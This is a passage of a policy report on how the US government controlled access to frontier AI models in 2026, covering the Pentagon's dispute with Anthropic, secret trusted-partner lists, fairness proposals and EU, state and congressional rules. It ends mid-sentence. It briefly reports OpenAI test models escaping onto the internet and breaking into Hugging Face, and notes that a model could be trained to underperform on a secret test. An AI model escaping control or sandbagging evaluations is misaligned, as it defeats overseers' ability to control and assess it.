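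About 20 customers had access at first, and OpenAI did not name them. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that appointees were choosing among companies: "No law. No process. No oversight." The general release came 13 days after the preview. Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", which sounds like permission, but the wording is the journalist's.

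OpenAI wanted to launch and said so, but it delayed for Lutnick, who had just issued an order against a competitor. The delay was therefore probably not voluntary, even if nobody threatened the company. Whether the pressure was lawful depends on whether Lutnick could lawfully have issued a similar order against OpenAI, and the legal case for applying such an order to ordinary users was weak.

### Who chose the partners in July

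CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported on 17 July that the administration was now dictating which organisations could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the companies' partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak now needed government approval under a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary.

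Both accounts could be true, because a developer might be free to stay out of the programme but have to accept the government's choices once it joined. The order's wording allows for this, since developers are to "collaborate" with the government on selecting partners and no provision establishes who decides if they disagree. It would help to know what happened when a developer wanted to admit an organisation that officials had rejected.

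After Lutnick withdrew the export controls on 30 June, no published rule obliged Anthropic to limit Mythos 5 to approved American organisations, but it still did, knowing that he could restore the controls. This seems to fit CNBC's account better than the White House's. The arrangement may not have lasted, since Anthropic was taking applications from security teams by October.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

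In an earlier dispute, officials had wanted fewer restrictions and had openly stated the consequences of refusal. Anthropic's usage policy barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

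According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February 2026 that it had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply-chain risk", a label Congress created for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Dario Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company.

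These measures rest on very different legal powers:

| Measure | Possible source of power | Position in the courts |
|---|---|---|
| Stop buying Claude for the military | A customer's ordinary freedom to choose suppliers | Nobody disputes it |
| Exclude Claude from military systems and contractors' military work | Two supply-chain statutes | Unlawful under one (August), lawful under the other (September) |
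| Bar Anthropic from all federal agencies for good | None that Lin accepted | Unlawful retaliation (August) |
| Forbid military contractors to do any business with Anthropic | None that Lin accepted | Unlawful (August) |
| Compel Anthropic to supply Claude without limits | Defense Production Act | Hegseth never used it, so no ruling |

If Hegseth had threatened only to buy from someone else, he would have been driving a hard bargain, and Anthropic would have had no grievance. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. But the ban on contractors' private dealings could have stopped an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude in its payroll department, which has nothing to do with military security. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and the company estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

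On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the statute before her concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, and that Anthropic did not fit that description. She also found that the officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising them, which violated the First Amendment. The evidence for this was strong. Hegseth's announcement had accused the company of arrogance and "corporate virtue-signaling". His threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that Anthropic was essential to national security rather than a danger to it. The day after the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

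On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a separate case under a different statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the majority counted Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse some tasks as manipulation, whatever the company's motive. According to PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), the majority also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing its contract terms, not for its public statements. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that her colleagues had read "manipulate" too broadly.

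The two courts disagreed about why the Pentagon acted, although the measures before them were not identical. The Pentagon used a lawful power over its own supplies if it acted because Anthropic would not sign, but misused that power if it acted because Anthropic had criticised it in the press. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defends the Pentagon, arguing that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. A commander's need to know whether a tool will work is a reason to remove Claude from military systems, but it does not justify the wider ban, which Lin's ruling still blocks.

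Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case in October. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

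The decision matters to developers that have never dealt with the Pentagon. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials who served under both parties warn that the ruling would let any administration "punish any company that falls out of favor". If they are right, a developer asked to delay a model must worry about its government contracts as well as its exports.

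### The constitutional law on informal pressure

The Supreme Court has dealt several times with officials who pressed one private party to silence another. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor lists of publications it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not punish anyone, but it reminded the distributor that it could recommend prosecutions. It also sent its lists to the police, who visited him to ask what he had done about them. He stopped selling the books. Four publishers sued, and the court held that this informal censorship violated the Constitution.

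In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had offered to be lenient with the insurance market Lloyd's over unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this, if true, was unconstitutional. Officials may argue for their views as forcefully as they like, but they may not use threats to punish or suppress other people's. To distinguish persuasion from threats, judges consider the official's tone, whether she had regulatory power over the listener, whether the listener understood her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned bad consequences for refusing. A lower court later held that Vullo was immune from paying damages, so the NRA gained little from its victory.

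In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to delete posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court rejected their claim by six votes to three without deciding whether the officials had acted unlawfully. The platforms had their own reasons to delete such posts, so the plaintiffs could not show that the government had caused them harm or was likely to do so again.

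Anthropic's complaint against the Pentagon fits this body of law well, since Hegseth and Trump publicly attacked the company's opinions while announcing the penalties. Lin relied on *Vullo* to reject the argument that a dispute over business terms cannot involve free speech. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not give a yes or no answer when she asked whether it would be unconstitutional to end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president.

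OpenAI would have had a much harder case over GPT-5.6. It could have pointed to Lutnick's power and to the recent example of Fable 5. But officials had made a polite request, and no one has reported that they mentioned any consequences. They were also worried about hacking, not about anyone's opinions. It is uncertain whether releasing a model counts as speech. A federal appeals court held in 2000, in a case about export controls on encryption, that source code does. But programmers write source code to be read as well as run, while nobody writes a model's weights or can read much in them. OpenAI's case would be much stronger if officials made a release depend on how the model answered political questions. The Center for American Progress fears that they could do this secretly.

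Unlike the users in *Murthy*, an excluded customer, such as a security firm that had planned to use GPT-5.6 in June, could easily show who had caused its loss, because OpenAI announced that it was limiting access at the government's request. *Bantam Books* would also help, because the publishers won even though the commission had pressured their distributor, not them. But the firm would probably lose the case, because it had lost the use of a tool rather than readers for its own books, and it would have had the model by the time a judge could hear the case.

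### The argument that this is a licensing system

Critics on the left and right argue that the administration has created a licensing system without a statute. The Center for American Progress makes the case at length, and Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion by 26 June. The argument has four premises:

1. Officials have decided when the public may use particular frontier models and who may use them earlier.
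2. A developer that refuses an official request can expect an export order or something equally costly.
3. No developer could sensibly accept that cost.
4. A developer that cannot sensibly release a model without officials' agreement needs their permission, whatever they call the arrangement.

The critics object to export controls and the fear of them. The administration's main reply is that section 3(c) of its order rules out mandatory licensing and that developers take part by choice, but section 3(c) does not change either of the things the critics object to.

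A better reply to the claim that refusal brings punishment is that the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 because of a particular security flaw, not because Anthropic had declined to cooperate. Mondaq notes that Anthropic had let the government examine Fable 5 before release. So the Center for American Progress is at least oversimplifying when it writes that the administration is punishing companies for not complying.

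The administration's own account partly supports the critics. If David Sacks is right that Anthropic refused to fix or withdraw the model, a developer declined a request and received a binding order soon afterwards. Other developers could conclude that refusing a request may lead to an order, even if the officials were sincerely worried about hackers.

Just Security suggests that a leading developer may instead cooperate because the arrangement makes it a partner of the government and helps to keep smaller competitors out. Altman publicly endorsed the June order, and an OpenAI executive told Politico that the company wanted mandatory evaluations because no lab should decide alone. On this account, the framework is a bargain between powerful parties, and the companies and customers outside it are the ones with a grievance. This explanation fits the August framework better than it fits OpenAI's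 unhappy launch in June.

"Licensing" also suggests a more orderly process than the one that took place. An applicant for a pilot's licence can look up the tests and knows who will mark them. The Foundation for American Innovation complains that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a model approved. The framework may have settled that for the companies that have read it. But if the leaks are right, it leaves out open models entirely, which would be a large gap in a licensing system.

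The argument is therefore strong for the weeks around the Fable 5 order and less certain since August. The critics would have to drop their claim that refusal is too dangerous if a developer declined the review, released a powerful closed model on its own schedule and got no response from the Commerce Department. The White House has not disclosed which companies take part, so the public cannot tell whether any developer has tried this.

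## Choosing who is let in: criteria, secrecy and appeal

Even if Congress had authorised the White House's review of new models and every developer had joined it willingly, officials could still choose the trusted partners unfairly. Trusted partners are the organisations that get a model before the public or with fewer restrictions. Officials could admit a company because its chief executive is friendly with a cabinet secretary, or reject a laboratory without reading its application.

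### What makes a selection fair

Early access gives defenders a head start only if most people have to wait, so any list will disappoint somebody. A fair process cannot prevent that, but it protects applicants against favouritism and mistakes. It has five elements:

- Criteria known in advance. Applicants can tell whether to apply and what they would have to change first, and officials find it harder to invent a reason afterwards.
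- Reasons. A rejected applicant learns which criterion it failed, so it can fix the problem or point out an error.
- Like cases treated alike. Two water utilities with the same equipment and equally good security should get the same answer, unless officials can name a relevant difference.
- A time limit. The GPT-5.6 preview lasted 13 days, so an official who took three weeks to decide would in effect have refused.
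- Review by someone other than the chooser. An official who has made a mistake is badly placed to notice it.

An applicant can hardly appeal a refusal without being given reasons, and those reasons are difficult to check if nobody has published the criteria.

A fair process can still apply a bad criterion. If officials announced that they would admit only the hundred largest American companies, applied that rule consistently and answered every application within a day, a rural hospital would still be excluded.

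Developers' own programmes also fall short, since OpenAI publishes detailed conditions but won't explain a refusal. An applicant it rejects can still try Google or Anthropic, whereas an organisation the government rejects may lose early access to all three companies' models. This is a good reason to hold the government to a higher standard.

### What is known about the White House list

About 100 organisations had access in early August, according to De Mooy. The Commerce Department cleared a similar number for Mythos 5 in June, and the two groups may be mostly the same. The government has not published the organisations' names or any criteria for choosing them. Companies still wanted to join. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggested in September that membership might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", though outsiders were confused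 about the programme.

The best evidence about how the list works comes from a lawsuit. In August the nonprofit Protect Democracy used the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records, to request the review framework and the documents naming the partners. It sued four agencies on 1 September. The two sides then agreed to narrow the request, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

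The refusal, dated 30 October, came with an index that describes each document without revealing its contents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a blog summary of the index, lists 30 records totalling 60 pages. One is the seven-page framework itself. Another 28 are messages sent to AI developers between 25 June and 17 September that identify the partners cleared for early access to a model. The government says it withheld these messages because the partners' names come from confidential customer lists that the developers had given to the Office of the National Cyber Director.

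This suggests that developers proposed names and officials decided which to clear. That would fit CNBC's July report, reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that the administration was dictating who got access. It would also fit a White House official's statement in the same report denying that the government approves private companies' releases. Clearing a customer is different from approving a release, although the distinction may not matter to the customer.

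If the names come from customer lists, an organisation that doesn't already buy from a leading developer may have no way to get access. Officials could have added others on their own initiative, but nothing in the index suggests they did.

The government withheld the framework partly under the national security exemption, which covers only classified information. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) says a White House official had acknowledged in August that the framework was unclassified, but added that this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The two positions are hard to reconcile, but both may be lawful, because officials can classify a document after someone has requested it, under stricter rules. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the matter as of early November.

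The list therefore fails the test of having criteria known in advance, and outsiders cannot assess it on the other four tests. Officials may be applying sensible internal criteria consistently, and they may have rejected nobody for a bad reason. But Protect Democracy worries about favouritism, and neither it nor the administration's supporters can currently show whether that worry is justified.

### Who gains and who is left out

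The documented effects are fairly modest. Some organisations used GPT-5.6 or Mythos 5 while others had to wait, and some developers learned the rules before their competitors did. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the White House went through the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia on 4 August.

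In June, G7 leaders discussed whether allied countries or companies could become trusted partners. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that it was still unclear whether any foreign government would qualify. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that decisions about who may use these models are quietly moving out of open politics.

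Most of the larger effects people discuss are predictions. Morrison Foerster, for example, advised developers in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* that joining early might let them help shape the networks of trusted partners.

| Group | Documented | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Large developers | Several saw the framework in August | Influence over who becomes a partner, according to Morrison Foerster |
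| Partner companies | Early use of GPT-5.6 or Mythos 5 | Knowledge that their competitors lack, according to Protect Democracy |
| Small and open-source developers | Mostly left out of the August talks | Lost customers, or a chance to catch up; Nolan reports both views |
| Academics and civil society | No published way to apply | No standing to negotiate for access, according to De Mooy |
| Rural hospitals | No published way to apply, though CISA has orders to help them get security tools | Indirect protection, if their software suppliers are partners |
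| Foreign allies | No public answer on whether they qualify | Slower access to defensive tools |

Predictions differ on whether open-source developers will gain or lose. Customers might prefer a closed model because it seems to have the government's approval, which would hurt companies that publish their weights. But those companies also avoid a 30-day review, which could help them catch up. Nobody seems to have measured either effect, and a few months is probably too short to do so.

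Academics who get a model on the day of its public release can still study it, but they cannot warn anyone about a fault before then. The government's testers and the partners are the only outsiders who can, and neither group has to publish what it finds.

If the supplier of the hospital's patient-record software is a partner, the supplier may find and repair flaws before attackers get the model. Protect Democracy points out that partners' clients have no way to know whether their suppliers have this access. A hospital might well want that information when choosing between two suppliers.

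The main benefit claimed for early access is that partners will repair flaws sooner, but the data on this are poor. The Glasswing figures from June cover partners whom Anthropic had chosen before the government became involved. No comparable public count seems to exist for the White House's partners, nor any count of the flaws they patched before a model's general release. The second count would be more useful, and the government could publish it without naming anyone.

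Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that the White House launched in July to coordinate repairs, has not filled the gap. It collects reports of flaws and ranks them by urgency but does not direct companies to fix them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Experts who spoke to Geller for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government's promises for it were overblown but agreed that it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

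A commercial service gives some idea of what restricted access can achieve. IBM and Red Hat used AI to find and fix more than 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java software, according to FOSS Force's *Lightwell Finds and Fixes 400+ Previously Unknown Java Vulnerabilities* (2026). At first, they let only financial companies submit software for repair. Nothing connects this service to the White House list, but it works in a similar way. The companies pass applicable fixes back to the open-source projects, so a hospital that uses the same software can install them for free. The hospital has to install them quickly, because attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw.

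### The argument for secrecy

The government warned in its October letter that releasing the records could cause "grave damage to national security". The letter gives outsiders little to judge this by, but one can make a strong case for secrecy.

Suppose the NSA announced that a model counts as covered once it can break into a certain type of industrial control system without human help. A foreign intelligence service would learn something about what the NSA can test, and perhaps which systems it considers weak. A developer wanting to avoid the review could train its model to stay just below the threshold, or to do badly on the test.

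A public list of partners would help attackers more directly. Some of these organisations have logins to models that will write exploits. An attacker who knew their names could send convincing fake emails to their staff, and would need to fool only one employee. The list would also show which banks and power companies were not partners and so might have more unpatched flaws.

Publishing selection criteria can also help attackers. If officials said they gave priority to water utilities with a particular make of pump controller, attackers would know which controller to study. Developers supplied their customer lists in confidence. If the government published them, competitors could poach the customers, and developers might share less next time.

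De Mooy replies that the government has dealt with this problem before. For decades, it has published the encryption key lengths and computer performance levels at which export controls apply, while keeping its assessment methods classified. A company could look up its obligations without learning how the government would test its product. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) similarly contrasts the NSA's classified tests with the European Union's AI Act, whose criteria for sorting models by risk are public.

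The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because anyone with the right equipment can measure a chip's speed, whereas the best measure of a model's hacking ability may be the secret test itself. De Mooy therefore suggests a public threshold, such as an amount of computing used in training, to tell developers that they may face a review, followed by the classified tests. She accepts that computing power is a crude measure, because developers can stay under the threshold and further training can add dangerous skills with little extra computing.

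Export controls also show a real disadvantage of publishing criteria. After the government published performance limits for AI chips in October 2022, Nvidia designed chips for China that stayed just within them, and a year later the government had to tighten the rules. But companies knew the limits at every stage, and the government could change them when they stopped working.

The argument that naming partners gives attackers targets is weaker than it first seems, at least for large companies. Anthropic named its main Glasswing partners in April. *OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber with major names* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI also identified the first organisations in its own programme that month. Attackers hardly needed a list to know that JPMorganChase was worth attacking. A small utility might have better reasons to stay anonymous, and the government could let each partner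 decide whether to be named.

The procedure is the hardest part to justify keeping secret, since an attacker gains nothing by learning which official hears appeals. Most criteria could also be public, with a classified annex for the few that reveal a weakness. Officials can send a refused applicant their reasons in a private letter instead of publishing them.

### Proposals for a fairer process

Few critics want the government to publish everything. On 9 September, a coalition of 28 members, including Public Citizen and Americans for Prosperity, wrote to President Trump asking for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. In the letter, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, the coalition accepted that some portions may have to stay confidential. Seven weeks later, the government withheld all seven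 pages from Protect Democracy.

The Ethical Tech Project (2026), a nonprofit that De Mooy advises, published ten principles for reviewing models before release:

1. Public thresholds for deciding which models the review covers.
2. Time limits, with release as the default when they expire.
3. Disclosed criteria for access.
4. Due process for developers.
5. Separation of the security review from leverage over unrelated matters.
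6. Public accountability.
7. Independent participation.
8. Neutrality between competitors.
9. Protection for people who report concerns.
10. Awareness of the risks that arise when AI agents interact.

The principle on leverage would stop officials from delaying an Anthropic model, or removing its customers from the access list, because of the company's dispute with the Pentagon. There is no evidence that they have done this, but Judge Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for its criticism, so it is reasonable to worry that they might.

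De Mooy and the project also offer five questions for judging any framework: which models it covers, how long a review may take and what happens if it overruns, who picks the organisations that get access and on what basis, how a developer can contest a decision, and what the government will tell the public and when.

De Mooy wants every review to end in one of a few defined outcomes, such as release, release with conditions or a limited delay, and to come with written reasons. A developer that disagreed could appeal to a different government authority. The public would get yearly figures on how many models were reviewed, how long the reviews took and what the government decided.

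Letting a model go ahead when time runs out, as De Mooy proposes, makes the check depend on the government's capacity to finish in time. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raises this problem about a proposed framework in which CAISI would test models but could not block them, and developers could release them if CAISI missed its deadline. De Mooy would let the government continue a restriction if it could cite a defined legal power and explain why, which reduces the risk but does not remove it.

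*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, objects that the director of the NSA both sets and applies the standards for deciding which models are covered, so no outsider is in a position to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and take no money from the developers they would assess. However, several depend on the Defense Department, which the NSA belongs to, so the centres would probably be less independent of the government than of OpenAI.

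The federation wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's technical standards agency, to publish criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA. The criteria would be based on an organisation's function. This could help a small group of programmers whose free software runs in thousands of hospitals, because the group's function would matter more than its size or its spending on AI.

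### A bank and a university laboratory apply

A regional bank in Kansas wants early access to a new model to check its payment systems. A university laboratory in New Mexico wants the same model to check an encryption library it maintains, which the bank and thousands of other organisations use. The bank gets access and the laboratory does not.

The government has published no application form, so the bank and the laboratory each ask the developer. The bank is a large customer. The developer includes it in the list it sends to the Office of the National Cyber Director, and an official clears the bank by email. The laboratory has a cheap academic account, and the developer tells it only that access is unavailable.

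The laboratory cannot tell who turned it down. The developer may never have put the laboratory's name forward, or an official may have removed it. The laboratory could ask for the records, but the government has already withheld 28 messages of this kind in full. It could sue, but it would have to identify a decision to challenge, and the only relevant document may be an email that was sent to another organisation and doesn't mention the laboratory.

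A constitutional claim would be difficult too, because the laboratory has no entitlement to early access. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a state university in Wisconsin declined to renew a teacher's one-year contract and gave no reason. The Supreme Court held that he had no constitutional right to a hearing, because nothing had entitled him to another year. Lin did hold that labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk had also violated its right to due process, according to Mondaq's *Anthropic Prevails On Claims In The Northern District Of California*, but the laboratory has only failed to get something it hoped for.

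The bank is better off, but it doesn't know why officials cleared it, so it can't tell what might end its access, such as a merger with a foreign bank or a change of AI supplier. If it lost access before the next model, it would know as little about the reason as the laboratory does.

Under the proposed safeguards, both would start with the published criteria. These might require an applicant to maintain software or systems that many people depend on, give each user a separate login, and keep records of what users do. The laboratory would see that it met the first condition but that its students shared a login, which it could fix before applying.

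If officials still refused the laboratory access, they would have to explain why. Secrecy need not prevent this, because the government already does something similar for people who need security clearances. Under a 1995 executive order, someone refused a clearance gets as detailed a written explanation as national security permits, and can appeal to a panel of at least three people, most of them from outside the security field. Officials might likewise tell the laboratory in writing that its records of users' activity were inadequate, while leaving out the intelligence behind their concern.

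Applicants would also need a deadline for decisions. De Mooy proposes releasing models by default when a deadline passes, but this would be a bad rule for admitting partners, since a criminal group posing as a security firm could get in if an official missed the deadline. Applications still undecided by then could instead go automatically to the reviewer.

The right of appeal would also need to extend beyond developers. De Mooy's fourth question and the Ethical Tech Project's fourth principle are both about developers, who already have lawyers and contacts in the White House. The laboratory needs an appeal more, and a reviewer with a security clearance could read the bank's file, which the laboratory could never do itself. If the bank's records were as poor as the laboratory's, the reviewer could tell officials to admit the laboratory or explain why they had treated the two differently.

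## Access rules that legislatures have passed or proposed

The White House could publish criteria and create an appeal for the bank and the laboratory without asking Congress, but it could also drop both whenever they became inconvenient. A statute would last until the legislature changed it, and could settle in advance who may restrict a model, for what reasons and for how long. Few legislatures have passed such a statute. Most existing laws on frontier models require developers to disclose information or take precautions, but let them decide who gets access.

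### The European Union

The European Parliament and the EU's member governments adopted the AI Act in 2024. The Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any such model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses this risk. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate models trained with less. These developers must test their models, including by attacking the safeguards, and must assess and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and protect their models from theft.

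None of these duties determines who may use a model, but Article 93 lets the Commission "request" that a developer restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The word "request" is misleading, because a developer that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

To demand that a developer reduce a risk, the Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" based on its own evaluation of the model. Somewhat oddly, the text requires only that a request for a more drastic measure, restriction or withdrawal, be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably expect strong evidence anyway, because EU law requires such measures to be proportionate.

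If the AI Office had received Amazon's report on Fable 5, it could have demanded access to the model, tested it and opened talks with Anthropic. The Commission would normally have had to give reasons for a restriction and allow Anthropic at least ten working days to reply, far longer than the company got in June. But it can skip the wait in urgent cases, so Anthropic might still have lost its European users overnight. The company could then have asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, though suing would not have automatically suspended the decision.

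The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. For models released before 2 August 2025, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to postpone the Act's rules on high-risk uses did not change these dates.

The code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet the Act's duties. The code is guidance, and Meta refused to sign it, but Meta must still comply with the Act. A developer that follows the code can use it to show compliance, while one that doesn't must do so in some other way. The White House accord has no such statute behind it, so a company that leaves the accord doesn't have to show compliance by other means.

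The code also comes close to a rule about trusted partners. It lists precautions a developer might take, including opening a model to vetted users first, widening access gradually and holding back the weights. The developer still picks the users, and the code doesn't specify how.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a disclosure law, and no official can stop a release under it. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks. Anyone who releases a frontier model must publish a report on it. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million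 per violation.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a similar ban on unreasonably risky releases. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amended law omits the ban and looks much more like California's. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

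SB 53 may still affect access indirectly, because a large developer must follow the framework it publishes. If Anthropic's framework promised to limit a certain kind of model to vetted users until the model's filters passed a test, releasing it to the public early would break the law. But Anthropic would have written that promise itself, and could change it by publishing a revised framework with its reasons for the change.

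The federal government has been trying to override these state laws. The December 2025 executive order that asked the FTC for a policy statement also created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that the department has since joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. He needs a court to find that it conflicts with the Constitution or federal law, or Congress to pre-empt it by passing a statute that displaces it.

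### China

China's rules are binding, but agencies wrote most of them. In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued interim measures on generative AI, citing broad statutes on cybersecurity, data and privacy. A company must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm before it can offer the public a service that could influence public opinion, which includes most chatbots. In practice, the filing requires the regulators' approval.

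This is an access rule because the public may not use a service that hasn't been through the process. A company that uses a model only internally does not need approval. The technical standard behind the assessment calls for testing a model with at least 2,000 questions and getting acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. Many of the unacceptable answers are political, and the rule has little to do with hacking.

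The agencies published a draft, took comments for a month, and then softened several requirements. A Chinese developer can also read the standard its model has to meet, while an American developer outside the White House's circle cannot read the one that applies to its own model.

### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026, two days after Trump signed his executive order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Its rules for frontier models closely follow California's. Large developers would publish a framework and report serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives were at risk, and government-licensed auditors would check them. The draft would also give CAISI, the Commerce Department's model-testing office, $100 million a year and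 a legal basis. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes that Congress has never formally authorised the office.

One provision in the draft would widen access by requiring large developers to let eligible maintainers of critical open-source software use their models for cybersecurity, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. If the draft became law, the university laboratory in New Mexico might have a legal claim to access.

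The draft would have had to go through as many as eight House committees, so its authors split it up. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven of the resulting bills had cleared the House Science Committee by September but none had reached the House floor.

The rules on catastrophic risk went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan, Obernolte and four others introduced on 23 July. It would add a power, not mentioned in the draft summary, for the Commerce Secretary to suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines this as a present or impending danger involving at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute to the danger by giving help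 with certain weapons that is not otherwise publicly available, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's control.

The procedure has several steps, which the bill's text, *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), sets out in detail:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination of the risk. He must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless he explains in writing why there is no time.
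2. He issues a provisional order, which states its basis, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them. It lapses after 45 days at the latest.
3. The developer can ask for a quick hearing, at which the secretary has to justify the order.
4. To continue the restriction, he must make a written finding with the facts and his main reasons. The final order lapses after 90 days, and he can renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that time.
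5. The developer can challenge the order in the federal district court in Washington, and then in the D.C. Circuit.

A developer that disobeyed an order could owe up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be crimes. Congress would receive a copy of every order.

The bill lets the secretary issue narrow orders that restrict use only by "particular persons or categories of persons", or only through particular channels. In June, Lutnick could have used such a power to cut off unidentified users while letting Anthropic's foreign engineers keep working on the fix.

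He would have had trouble justifying even that order, because he would have needed to show that Fable 5 offered dangerous help that people could not get elsewhere, and Anthropic's tests of other models contradicted that. But he could have acted first on a preliminary determination, without a technical assessment. The actual order lasted 18 days, within the 45-day limit, so Anthropic might have lost the same 18 days. It would at least have known the government's reasons and could have demanded a hearing.

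Officials may also be able to get around the bill. Its emergency power would be the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. But an official who preferred export controls could cite a different ground, such as the risk that foreign military intelligence would get the model, which is roughly what Lutnick did. The emergency power also wouldn't cover a request like the one made to OpenAI in June.

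### The AI Kill Switch Act and the AI Incident Reporting Act

The day Trahan and Obernolte introduced their bill, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. That week OpenAI had admitted that models it was testing had escaped onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require the largest developers to be able to stop a model from running, cut off individual accounts and shut the whole system down. It would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, the Homeland Security Secretary, acting through the director of CISA, could order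 a company to use these abilities.

The secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred outside testing. There are four kinds:

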